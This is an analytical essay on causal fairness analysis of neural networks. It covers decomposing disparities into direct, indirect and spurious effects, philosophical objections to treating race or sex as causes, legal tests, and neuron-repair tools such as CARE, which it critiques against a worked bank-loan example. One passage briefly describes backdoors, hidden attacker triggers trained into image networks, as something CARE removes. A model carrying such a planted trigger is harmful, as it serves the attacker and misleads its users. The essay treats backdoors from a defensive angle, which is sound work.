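Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, applied such a decomposition to race in the Adult data, where white people were 10.4 percentage points more likely than others to earn over $50,000 a year. The researchers attributed 1.5 points to a direct effect of race and 3.2 points to an indirect effect through mediators such as education, occupation and working hours. They classed the remaining 5.7 points as spurious, arising from age, sex and marital status. These figures describe recorded incomes, not a network's output, but a network trained to predict those incomes would learn from the same differences.

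The spurious part, 5.7 of the 10.4 points, depends on the assumption that race does not affect marital status. If race does affect it, some of those 5.7 points belong to the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim counted marital status as a mediator in their own study of salaries by gender. I trust the total much more than any of its parts.

A decomposition can also find effects where there is almost no gap. In data on home loans in Washington State in 2016, Kohankhaki and colleagues found that acceptance rates for Asian and other applicants differed by only 0.5 percentage points. They estimated a direct effect of 3.0 points against Asian applicants, which was nearly cancelled by indirect and spurious effects of 0.9 and 1.7 points in the other direction. The recorded mediators were income and loan amount, so the "direct" effect may include differences in credit history or other omitted factors.

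Dutta and colleagues use the term "masked disparity" for an influence that is hidden from the statistics in this way. The loan program that rejects some applicants because of their race and favours others equally often is one case. Dutta and colleagues give the example of a company that shows an advertisement for a software job to men with good coding skills and to women with poor ones. If half of each group codes well, the group gap is zero, but the women suited to the job never see the advertisement.

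A flip test would detect both cases, because the protected attribute acts directly, but it would miss a case in which two proxies cancel each other out. For example, a network without a gender input might favour a neighbourhood where more men live and an occupation where more women work. The group gap and the flip rate could then both be zero even though gender affected many individual decisions through the proxies.

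### Building the missing links into a network

In an ordinary network, changing one input never changes another, so every input's indirect effect is zero. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add connections between the inputs, following a causal graph that the developer supplies. In their example of predicting income, socioeconomic status affects education, and both affect a person's job.

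Each round of training has two phases:

1. The researchers freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network in the usual way.
2. They feed in only the inputs that have no causes in the graph, let the new connections calculate the others, and train everything together. A penalty discourages calculated inputs that differ from the recorded ones.

On synthetic data with known causal effects, the average error in total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which ignores links between inputs. On protein data, it was 0.22, compared with 0.71. Predictions were about as accurate as an ordinary network's.

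The evidence on indirect effects, which are the point of the method, is weaker. Its average error on the synthetic data was 1.67, barely better than the 1.72 of an existing method based on Shapley values. None of the datasets concerned discrimination. For a dataset on car fuel consumption, the researchers drew the causal graph themselves and checked its arrows by asking the language model GPT-3.5.

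Reddy and colleagues also describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. By their definitions, these are 0.10 and 0.30 for the bank, which add up to 0.40 rather than 0.70. The interaction accounts for the other 0.30. Yes-or-no decisions cause a further problem, because a connection that predicts neighbourhood from gender would output the averages, 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Every man would then score at least 1.2 and no woman more than 0.6, so the network would approve all the men and none of the women, an effect of 1.0.

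Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, leave the trained network unchanged and model the links between its inputs separately. They want to distinguish what an input itself contributes from what it passes on from other inputs. They compare this to a relay race in which runner A hands over the baton late and runner B loses more time. B's intrinsic contribution to the team's delay is only the time B lost.

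In the same way, neighbourhood should get credit only for the variation that gender does not explain. The method assigns each input an independent background factor, U, for whatever determines it apart from the other inputs. The intrinsic causal contribution of input j, given a set I of other inputs, is

φ(output | U of I and j) − φ(output | U of I)

where φ is the share of the output's variance that the listed factors account for. The result depends on which inputs are already in I, so one version of the method averages over every order that puts causes before their effects.

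For the bank, the variance of the decision is 0.2475. Gender alone accounts for 0.1225 of it, gender and neighbourhood together account for 0.2225, and all three inputs account for all of it. Averaged over the three permitted orders, gender's share is about 50%, neighbourhood's 46% and age's 4%. If we reversed the arrow, so that neighbourhood affected gender, neighbourhood's share would be 82% and gender's 13%. That direction is implausible for gender, but the right direction is much less obvious for inputs such as income and neighbourhood. A share of variance also has no sign, so the developer cannot tell from it which group an input favours.

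Saha and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, among other datasets. The version described above ranked recidivism as the most important input, while most existing methods ranked the number of prior offences well ahead of it. To investigate the disagreement, the researchers trained classifiers on one input at a time. On a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, the classifier trained on recidivism scored 0.8964 and the one trained on prior offences scored 0.8912. That difference is too small to settle which ranking is right, and predictive accuracy does not measure causal contribution. The method also assumes a correct causal graph with no hidden common causes.

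### Which paths are legitimate?

The classic dispute over paths concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Men were 14% more likely than women to be admitted, but women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Gender could therefore affect admission indirectly, through the choice of department. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) note that using gender itself would certainly be unacceptable, but many people might accept using department choice.

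They connect this distinction to two legal doctrines. Disparate treatment concerns decisions that use the protected attribute, so it corresponds to a direct effect. Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. An employer may defend such a practice as a business necessity, meaning that it serves a real need of the job. In the American case Griggs v. Duke Power, the company required a high-school diploma, which disadvantaged applicants of some races. The court found that the company's business did not justify the requirement.

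If the bank could justify its use of neighbourhood in this way, it could hold women's addresses fixed and admit to unexcused discrimination of only 0.10, while a rejected applicant's lawyer could hold men's addresses fixed and claim 0.40. Both ways of splitting the effect would be correct, so a rule that excuses certain paths also has to specify whether the interaction is excused.

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as an unjustified direct effect of one variable on another, and disparity as any causal effect whose path includes a bias. By their definitions, Duke Power had a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity. They apply the same reasoning to redlining, which means refusing services to people from certain areas. Even if an insurer could justify using postcodes, the outcome would still be unfair if racial bias had kept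 people out of some neighbourhoods. The landlords' preference for men would likewise make the bank's decisions unfair to women, although the bank might not be responsible. Traag and Waltman consider whether an effect is justified to be an ethical question that data cannot answer. They also acknowledge a dispute over whether characteristics such as race can be causes at all.

Grabowicz and colleagues worry that business necessity excuses too much. A company could defend almost any input that improves its predictions, and if nothing limits the influence of a permitted path, it can carry the same discrimination as the forbidden one. They would let the bank use neighbourhood, but only with the influence neighbourhood would have if the model also had gender as an input. If past discrimination has distorted an input, such as salary, they would first correct that input in the same way.

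Dutta and colleagues divide the inputs instead. Critical inputs, such as weightlifting ability for firefighters, may influence decisions even if they create a disparity. Others, such as reference letters, may be used to improve predictions only if they do not add to the disparity. The researchers argue that sorting causal paths is not enough to enforce this rule, because two inputs can reveal gender together when neither does alone. For example, the result of a required test might encode the applicant's gender, with the code reversed at random in half the cases, while a second input records whether it was reversed. All of gender's influence runs through the test, which is a critical input, so a path-based rule would excuse it, even though the network could not have used gender without the second input.

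Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) calculate how much accuracy is lost by removing the effect along each path. They train networks with a penalty that pushes the effects along forbidden paths to zero. Effects along permitted paths have to stay the same size as in the data, which partly addresses the worry about unlimited influence. When they predicted salaries from 2018 US census data, removing gender's indirect effect reduced accuracy the most. Removing its direct effect narrowed the gap between men's and women's predicted salaries the most for each unit of accuracy lost.

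Such figures could matter in court, since some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as part of a justification. But accuracy here means how closely the network's predictions match the salaries that employers paid. If those employers underpaid women, a fairer network's predictions have to differ from those salaries, and part of the measured loss of accuracy comes from correcting the underpayment. Dutta and colleagues similarly point out that a network can reproduce historical decisions perfectly, along with the discrimination in them.

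## Does changing the gender field measure discrimination?

All the calculations so far treat gender as something that can change while the rest of the person stays the same, except for what the change affects. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars deny that gender or race can change in this way. If they are right, a flip rate might accurately measure something other than discrimination.

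### Must a cause be something we can change?

The older objection comes from the statistician Paul Holland, who wrote in 1986 that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes. An experimenter can assign a drug to someone but cannot assign their race. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland therefore argues that race is not a causal variable in this sense, although it can help explain why a real treatment affects some groups more than others.

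*Race, Causation, and Underdetermination* presents the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: all causes are manipulable, race is a cause, and race is not manipulable. Much depends on what "manipulable" means, and *Causal Agnosticism about Race* points out that Holland did not define it. It can't mean "manipulable in practice". No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but smoking can still be a cause because we know what the experiment would look like.

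*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) uses this example to argue that the real difficulty with race is that too many different experiments could count as changing it. Altering a fetus's genes might be one, but it would tell us little about a job applicant whom an employer rejected last week, because she would have led a different life and might never have applied. Traag and Waltman raise the same kind of problem for scientific papers, asking how anyone could make one more interdisciplinary without also changing its topic or style.

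The key issue for Weinberger is whether race can vary independently of a person's other properties. If changing someone's race changed everything else about them, we could not tell whether race caused an outcome or was only evidence for it.

### Features that make up the category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that sex and race can't vary independently in this way. In their first example, an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" in a causal diagram implies that all Catholics could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this relation constitutive rather than causal. Hydrogen atoms are likewise part of what a water molecule is, so a molecule that loses one is no longer water.

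They say the same about sex and the choice of university department. The usual analysis of the Berkeley admissions data holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex. But in their view, the social pattern that steers men towards mathematics and women away from it is part of what sex means in our society, so holding the department fixed removes part of what sex is.

They support this with an argument about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be irrational and unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. It would become more like sex discrimination if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from certain careers.

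The earlier question about the bank was how to split the 0.70 gap into direct and indirect parts. According to this objection, the gap has no such separate parts if living in the poor neighbourhood is part of what it means to be a woman in that town.

The earlobe example explains why sex discrimination is especially serious, but it doesn't rule out detecting it by changing one feature. In earlier work, Kohler-Hausmann imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Weinberger replies that giving a commoner a cape would be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently, even though it wouldn't explain why Royals are privileged.

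Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply similar criticisms to explanations of individual decisions. They imagine Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000 and is refused a loan. It is much less clear what it means to say she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina than if she had earned $60,000, which is fairly clear. The claim about race requires us to say what being Latina is and which imaginary Nora is otherwise similar enough to the real one. They argue that perhaps only a biological view of race makes this change as simple as the method requires, and they reject that view as scientifically outdated. They recommend that developers state which view of race they are using, whom they consulted about it and why they held particular facts fixed.

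*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to treat race as a cause without assuming that race is biological. It uses the analogy of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, for example from crimson to cyan. Redness still causes the pecking, because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird. Race could likewise be a cause even if names, schools and addresses are part of what it is, as long as different ways of changing it have roughly the same effect.

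This condition can fail. For example, changing the name on a CV from Greg to Jamal may not have the same effect as changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. The condition also fails for the bank if we count neighbourhood as part of gender, because changing the neighbourhood affects three times as many decisions as changing the gender entry.

### Studying the perceived attribute

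Many social scientists avoid the question of what race is by studying the effects of perceived race. In a well-known audit, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers chose the names using birth certificates and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names but were not perceived that way by the people surveyed.

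Weinberger calls this signal manipulation, because the audit changes a signal of race to learn about the effect of race. He compares it to testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race also affects how people interpret other facts about them. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black and a white suspect, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the Black suspect's unremarkable. The suspects are then alike in where they were arrested but different in how unusual it seems for them to be there. Researchers therefore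 have to decide which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and they can't settle that with statistics.

Weinberger accepts that signal manipulation has limits. Academics restaged a 2016 presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, both copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. Gender could still have had an effect, because people may interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer test might change the gestures too, but then it is hard to say what should stay the same. Signal manipulation works best when the decision-maker sees only a few signals of race or gender, as with a CV.

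### Does the objection apply to a network?

A network that reads a form is an even easier case. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes a person's true features from the inputs entered into an algorithm, and we can change the inputs without knowing how the true features affect one another. The bank's flip rate for gender is therefore 25% regardless of what gender is.

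We can also check whether a network counts the same fact differently for different people, as in the Brownsville example. The neuron h1 adds a point for an address in the rich neighbourhood only if the gender field is "man". A developer can read this in the formula, whereas a researcher has to infer what a prosecutor was thinking.

However, the result depends on which attributes the form records. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant who has a same-sex partner, and all the applicants have partners. If the form records the applicant's sex and the partner's sex, changing the applicant's sex flips every decision. If it records the applicant's sex and sexual orientation instead, changing the applicant's sex flips no decisions, even though the software rejects the same people.

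The US Supreme Court faced the same choice in Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), after an employer fired a gay man. As Mossé and colleagues explain, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenting justices compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. We can test either comparison on a network, but we can't learn from the results which one to use.

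The bank has a similar choice. For a woman from the poor neighbourhood, changing only the gender entry never leads to a loan, but changing both gender and neighbourhood always does. Both results describe the network correctly. Which one is relevant to discrimination depends on whether the bank can fairly treat people differently because of where they live.

In *Race as a Cause*, Woodward (2026) suggests keeping causal analysis but replacing unclear claims about race as a cause with claims about specific mechanisms. Developers would then state which entries they changed and which they held fixed. For example, they could write "changing the gender entry alone flips 25% of decisions", which is a much safer claim than "gender causes 25% of decisions".

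### People who could not exist

Impossible records, such as the never-married husbands in the census example, would be a problem even if everyone agreed about what gender is. On a form that also records household role, changing only a married woman's gender entry produces a male wife. If the training data contained no such records, the network had no examples to learn from. No applicant will ever receive the output for such a record, so a change in output after the edit is poor evidence of how the network treats real people.

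Developers can add constraints to prevent this, in at least two ways:

- **Discarding impossible records.** The test leaves out anyone whose changed record would break a rule, such as "no man is a wife". The flip rate then describes only the remaining people, and in this example it leaves out every wife.
- **Repairing them.** The test changes "wife" to "husband" along with the gender entry. This keeps married people in the test, but the result is now the effect of changing two entries together.

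Either constraint keeps impossible records out of the flip rate, but leaves open whether a realistic change of gender should also change the person's neighbourhood or occupation.

Excluding rare profiles as well can remove the comparisons the test needs. In each of the bank's four pairs of profiles that differ only in gender, one profile makes up only 5% of applicants. A rule that excluded profiles making up less than 10% of applicants would leave no pairs to test.

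Mossé and colleagues raise a similar concern about audits, where a pair of matching CVs may describe a typical group of white applicants but a small, unusual or even non-existent group of Black applicants. They reject comparisons with groups that don't exist but argue that a rare group can still matter. For example, an auditor may believe that Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same job opportunities as their white classmates, even if there are few such students.

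At the bank too, the only women whose decisions depend on the gender entry belong to a rare group.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The flip test closely resembles one legal test of disparate treatment. In a passage from Bostock that Mossé and colleagues quote, the court says to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) proposes using causal measurements of algorithms as evidence in such cases.

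But the flip test can give a different answer from the law. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, also prohibits practices in which sex was a "motivating factor" alongside other factors. Suppose an employer used the bank's network to choose staff and raised the threshold from 1 to 1.75. The employer would reject all younger applicants from the rich neighbourhood, so changing their gender would not flip any decisions. The women would still score one point less than the men because of their gender, and they might argue that gender was a motivating factor.

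A flip test can also miss deliberate discrimination. An employer who wanted to exclude women could remove gender from the form and select by neighbourhood instead. The flip rate would be zero, but deliberately using a proxy to exclude women is still disparate treatment.

The flip test is unsuited to disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral. It gives zero for the bank's network trained without gender, even though the group gap is 0.60. A disparate impact claim would naturally start with that gap, and the next question would be whether the bank can justify using neighbourhood.

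The federal government has reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give this work low priority. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII lets employees bring disparate-impact claims themselves.

Binkyte and colleagues also propose asking whether the outcome would have been different without the algorithm. They compare a protected attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's decisions. We can compare the bank's two networks the same way. If landlords' preference for men explains where people live, the total effect of gender fell from 0.70 to 0.60 when the bank removed gender and retrained. The bank could truthfully call its new network an improvement, even though it approves men at four times the rate of women.

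## How can unfairness be traced to single hidden neurons?

When the bank deleted gender and retrained, its new network still approved men at four times the rate of women. The bank could instead keep its existing network and, without retraining, change only the weights that make it unfair. But even a small network can have thousands of weights, so a developer needs a way to choose which ones to change.

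CARE (causality-based repair), a tool built by Sun and colleagues, scores each hidden neuron by freezing it and measuring how unfair the network is in that state. It then adjusts the weights of the neurons with the highest scores. Zhang and Sun run the same kind of experiment but use the scores to choose between established remedies, such as reweighing the training data.

### Scoring a neuron

CARE starts with a measure of unfairness for one person. It takes a record x and a copy x′ that differs only in the protected attribute, and calculates

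y = |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the network's output for the favourable class, before any threshold turns it into a decision. For the bank, f is the loan score, and y averages 0.5, the mean effect of changing the gender entry.

The score of a hidden neuron h, which Sun and colleagues call its causal attribution, is

E[y | do(h = β)]

CARE estimates it by drawing a sample of records, running each record and its copy through the network with h frozen at β, and averaging the differences. It repeats this for every hidden neuron, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons.

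Sun and colleagues write this quantity as an ACE, but it subtracts nothing, unlike the average causal effects in earlier sections. Freezing a neuron that has no influence on the output therefore gives a score equal to the network's ordinary unfairness, 0.5 in the bank's case, rather than zero. The definition also doesn't specify β, and the choice can matter a lot.

Many other tools rank neurons by gradients. Sun and colleagues object that gradients reflect correlation, whereas repairing a network requires knowing causes. This objection seems mistaken, because a gradient in a network is the effect of a very small intervention. Freezing a neuron has the advantage of making a large change, so it can detect effects that a gradient misses, like the one on younger women from the rich neighbourhood.

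### From scores to new weights

CARE uses the scores as follows:

1. Measure the group gap, and stop if it is already below a chosen limit.
2. Score every hidden neuron, sort the scores and take the top 10%.
3. Search for new weights for those neurons.
4. Measure accuracy and the group gap again, and reject the repair if accuracy has fallen too far or the gap is still above the limit.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation, a technique modelled on flocks of birds. Each of 20 "particles" is a complete set of weights for the chosen neurons. At every step, a particle with position x and velocity v moves according to

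v ← 0.8v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position that this particle has found, g is the best that any particle has found, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. Sun and colleagues start all the particles at the original weights with zero velocity. If the program did exactly this, no particle would ever move, because x, p and g would be identical, so it presumably adds some variation.

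The best position is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − α) × flip rate + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α is the importance of accuracy. Suppose the search tries weights that approve everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody else. This reduces the bank's flip rate from 25% to zero. If the bank counts its past decisions as correct, accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, as it did for the network trained without gender. With α = 0.8, the value falls from 0.05 to 0.04, so the search prefers the new weights. With α = 0.9, it rises from 0.025 to 0.045, so the search keeps the old ones.

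CARE measures unfairness in three ways. It uses the difference in scores within pairs to choose neurons, the flip rate to search for weights, and the group gap to check the result. For the bank's network these are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.70. Neurons that look important by the first measure may not matter for the third.

### How well the repairs worked

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three networks for tabular data. One predicted income from census records, another creditworthiness, and the third whether a bank's clients would open a savings deposit.

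| Network | Protected attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 139 neurons | Race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 72% | 3.2 |
| Census income, 139 neurons | Age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Census income, 139 neurons | Gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 46% | 2.2 |
| German Credit, 146 neurons | Age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 99% | 0 |
| German Credit, 146 neurons | Gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 28% | 0 |
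| Bank Marketing, 143 neurons | Age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 95% | 1.3 |

CARE reduced unfairness by an average of 61.9%. Sun and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 points, although the six losses in the table average about 1.5. An earlier method from the same group reduced unfairness by 45.1% and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. It builds a Markov chain, a simplified statistical model of the network, and adjusts the neurons to which that model is most sensitive. CARE took between two and seven minutes for each complete repair on an ordinary dual-core computer.

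The percentages make some of the repairs sound larger than they were. For gender in the census network, CARE picked 13 neurons, and the repair reduced the gap by 46%. That was a drop of 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about two points. I doubt many developers would accept that trade.

Sun and colleagues set the limit for the gap at 1%, which they describe as strict, and say that CARE successfully repaired all the networks. But three of the six gaps were still above 1% after repair, so those repairs failed the algorithm's own final check. All six gaps were below 5%, a limit Sun and colleagues consider more realistic, but three had been below 5% before repair.

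The credit network's accuracy is also suspicious, at 100% both before and after repair. Zhang and Sun's network for the German Credit data reached 63.3%. The perfect score suggests Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on records the network had memorised, in which case we can't infer from the zeros in the last column how the repairs would affect new applicants.

The most serious limitation is that the tests sampled each input independently. Men and women in the samples therefore have the same neighbourhoods, jobs and education on average, so only the protected attribute itself can produce a gap between them. If we sampled the bank's applicants this way, the gap would be 0.25 instead of 0.70. CARE's gaps are therefore closer to the effect of changing the gender entry than to the difference real men and women would experience.

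### Did the scores pick the right neurons?

To test the scoring step, Sun and colleagues repeated the repairs with neurons chosen in other ways. These are the averages over the six fairness tasks:

| Weights adjusted | Reduction in gap | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by CARE's scores | 62% | 1.5 |
| The same number of random neurons | 74% | 11.8 |
| The same number, chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 |
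| All neurons | 68% | 20.1 |

Changing the weights of randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than changing the weights of the neurons CARE chose. CARE's changes lost about an eighth as much accuracy. That helps anyone who has to keep using the network, but it is weak evidence that the chosen neurons were the source of the unfairness. A tool that picked neurons with little influence on anything could produce similar results, because changing their weights would have little effect on accuracy.

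The comparison also favours CARE in two ways. Sun and colleagues chose α for each task after seeing how it affected CARE's repairs, then used the same values for random neurons. Their gradient method ranked neurons by their effect on the favourable output rather than on unfairness. It therefore tended to select neurons that affected everyone's decision, and changing those would reduce accuracy.

Among later work, *FairFLRep* (2025) returns to gradients to find faulty neurons. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses CARE as a point of comparison and adds penalties for changing weights and activations during the repair. *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2024) criticises both gradient and causal methods for relying on good examples of the fault and on rules of thumb for selecting neurons. CARE's 10% cut-off is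 one such rule of thumb, since the bad neurons might make up 1% or 40% of a given network.

### Using the scores to choose a remedy

Zhang and Sun applied nine established remedies to ten combinations of network and protected attribute, and the group gap got worse in 18 of the 90 cases. One remedy improved the census network's fairness by about 4% for gender but worsened it by 20% for race. Trying every remedy on every network takes a lot of time, so they looked for a way to predict which kind would work.

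Their score for a neuron averages over several frozen values:

average interventional expectation = (1/k) × the sum of E[y | do(h = v)] over k values v

The values for a neuron are evenly spaced between its lowest and highest outputs on the training data, and the values for a categorical input are all of its categories. The outcome y is the unfairness of the whole network, measured as either the group gap or the flip rate.

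They average the raw expectations rather than the causal effects because the effects of any neuron would average to zero. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measure each effect from a baseline that is the mean over all the values.

A neuron or input is "responsible" for unfairness if its average exceeds the unfairness of the untouched network. Zhang and Sun then measure how unevenly the responsible ones share the blame, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the mean. The choice of remedy follows from these figures:

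1. If no more than 10% of the inputs and no more than 10% of the neurons are responsible, adjust the network's decisions after it has made them.
2. Otherwise, if the scores vary more among the responsible inputs than among the responsible neurons, correct the training data.
3. Otherwise, change the way the network learns.

The reasoning is that a remedy has a better target when a few parts bear much more of the blame than the others.

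In the census network, the gap between gender groups was 0.249 before any remedy. Three of the 12 inputs (25%) and 33 of the 124 hidden neurons (26.6%) scored higher than this, so the first rule doesn't apply. The coefficient of variation was 0.041 for the three inputs and 0.152 for the 33 neurons, so the third rule applies and the developer should change the training process. The best change of this kind, training the network under a fairness constraint, narrowed the gap by 0.248, almost all of it.

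The chosen kind of remedy narrowed the group gap the most in seven of the ten cases. The other three all involved COMPAS, where changing uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap the most but lowered accuracy by more than 30 points. When Zhang and Sun subtracted the loss of accuracy from the improvement in fairness, their choice was best in all ten cases for the group gap and in eight for the flip rate.

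The ten-out-of-ten result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule chooses only among three kinds of remedy. For the two kinds that act during or after training, Zhang and Sun then select the method with the best results. The ten cases also come from the same four networks whose results they used to design the rule. Subtracting accuracy from fairness gives a point of each equal weight, but a bank and a rejected applicant might weigh them differently.

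Very small differences decided some of the remedies. For gender and race together on COMPAS, the two coefficients were 0.0018 and 0.002. In the same case, about 107 of the 124 hidden neurons (86.3%) counted as responsible. The rule may still have led to a good remedy, but it didn't trace the unfairness to anything in particular.

### The freezing test on the loan network

We can check this directly on the bank's network because we already know that every flip passes through h1. The table shows the result of freezing each neuron at every value it can take.

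| Intervention | Who gets a loan | Flip rate | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Men from the rich neighbourhood, and older women from it | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| h1 = 0 | Older people from the rich neighbourhood | 0 | 0.30 |
| h1 = 1 | Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| h2 = 0 | Men from the rich neighbourhood | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| h2 = 1 | Men from the rich neighbourhood | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| h2 = 2 | Everyone | 0 | 0 |

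The average flip rate is 0 for h1 and (0.50 + 0.50 + 0) / 3 = 0.33 for h2, compared with 0.25 for the untouched network. Under Zhang and Sun's rule, h2 is therefore responsible for the unfairness and h1 is not, even though h2 has no connection to gender and gender would have no effect without h1.

CARE's own measure ranks the neurons in the same order. With h1 frozen, changing gender never changes the score, so h1 gets 0. With h2 frozen at any value, changing gender still changes the score by one point in the rich neighbourhood, so h2 gets 0.5. If "top" means highest, CARE would repair h2 first.

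For the group gap, the averages are 0.15 for h1 and 0.53 for h2, both below the baseline of 0.70. Freezing each input, while still sorting applicants by their real gender, gives 0.45 for gender, 0.25 for neighbourhood and 0.70 for age, none above the baseline. By this measure, nothing in the network is responsible for the gap of 70 percentage points, so under Zhang and Sun's first rule the bank would leave the network unchanged and adjust the network's decisions afterwards.

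### What the score measures

A frozen neuron has the same output for the woman's record and the otherwise identical man's, so it cannot pass on any difference between them. Any unfairness that remains must come through other parts of the network.

The score is therefore a direct effect of gender, in the sense used in earlier sections, with the neuron as the intermediate variable. Statisticians call it a controlled direct effect because the intermediate variable is fixed at one value for everybody. It measures how unfair the network would be if this neuron stopped responding to applicants, so a neuron that carries all the unfairness gets the lowest possible score.

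A score above the baseline means that freezing the neuron increased unfairness on average. In the untouched network, h2 gives older women from the rich neighbourhood enough points to get a loan without h1. If we freeze h2 at 0 or 1, they lose that chance, and gender decides the outcome for everyone in the neighbourhood. So the rule counts h2 as responsible for unfairness that it normally reduces. The 33 "responsible" neurons in the census network might also reduce unfairness, since the gap was larger on average when Zhang and Sun froze them. The neurons that caused the gap are more likely to be among the other 91.

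Freezing makes more sense for another of CARE's tasks, removing backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network, so that a small mark on any image makes the network give the answer the attacker wants. The outcome y is the network's output for that answer on a single image. If freezing a neuron at some value pushes the output towards the attacker's answer, the neuron probably helps produce it. CARE's repairs reduced the success of such attacks by more than 99% on average, compared with 6.4% when random neurons were repaired. This success doesn't carry over to unfairness, where the outcome is a comparison between two runs of the network and freezing a neuron removes its part in that comparison.

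All this assumes that CARE puts the highest scores first. Sun and colleagues suggest this order but don't state it. They describe the chosen neurons as those that contribute most to the fault, and their algorithm sorts the scores and takes the top 10%. Their GitHub repository, sunbingsmu/care, has scripts for the backdoor and safety tasks but refers readers to a separate repository, Socrates, for the fairness task. Anyone relying on the fairness results should check there which way the program sorts the scores and whether it subtracts a baseline first.

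Zhang and Sun's printed algorithm has a similar ambiguity. It empties its list of results before testing each new value, so it would return only the last result instead of the average. The last value tested for h2 is 2, which gives a flip rate of zero, so h2 would be judged not responsible instead of responsible. Their written definition clearly specifies the average, so this may just be a printing error.

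A simple change to the score points to the right neuron. If we subtract the frozen flip rate from the original one, we get the unfairness that freezing removes:

h1: 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

h2: 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08

We could also use the Shapley value to divide the reduction between the two neurons, as Datta and colleagues did for inputs. Freezing both neurons makes every decision the same, so the flip rate is zero. Averaging each neuron's contribution over the two possible orders of freezing gives 0.29 for h1 and −0.04 for h2, which add up to the full reduction of 0.25.

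Even with this version, freezing a neuron can make a network fair by making it useless. Setting h2 to 2 eliminates every flip only because everyone gets a loan. A developer should therefore check the approval rate or accuracy alongside the reduction in flips. Other methods avoid part of the problem. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares a neuron's on and off states. Activation patching finds h1 because it gives the neuron a different value instead of holding it constant.

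### A good place to repair

Blaming the wrong neuron need not lead to a bad repair. Suppose the bank changes only h2, by doubling the weight it gives to neighbourhood:

h2 = max(0, 2N + A)

Everyone from the rich neighbourhood now gets at least one point from h2 alone, and nobody from the poor neighbourhood gets more than half a point. The network approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody else. The flip rate is zero, and 5% of decisions have changed, which is the fewest changes that could remove every flip.

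The bank could get the same decisions by repairing h1 instead. It would remove the gender input and the −1, leaving h1 = max(0, N), so gender would make no difference at any threshold. The repair to h2 leaves the extra point for men in place and only keeps it from affecting decisions at the current threshold. If the bank later raised the threshold to 1.25 with h2 repaired this way, all men from the rich neighbourhood would still get loans but younger women from it would not, so the old discrimination would return.

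At the current threshold, CARE's final check with independently sampled inputs would give a group gap of zero for both repairs, so it could not distinguish them. The gap among the bank's real applicants would still be 0.60.

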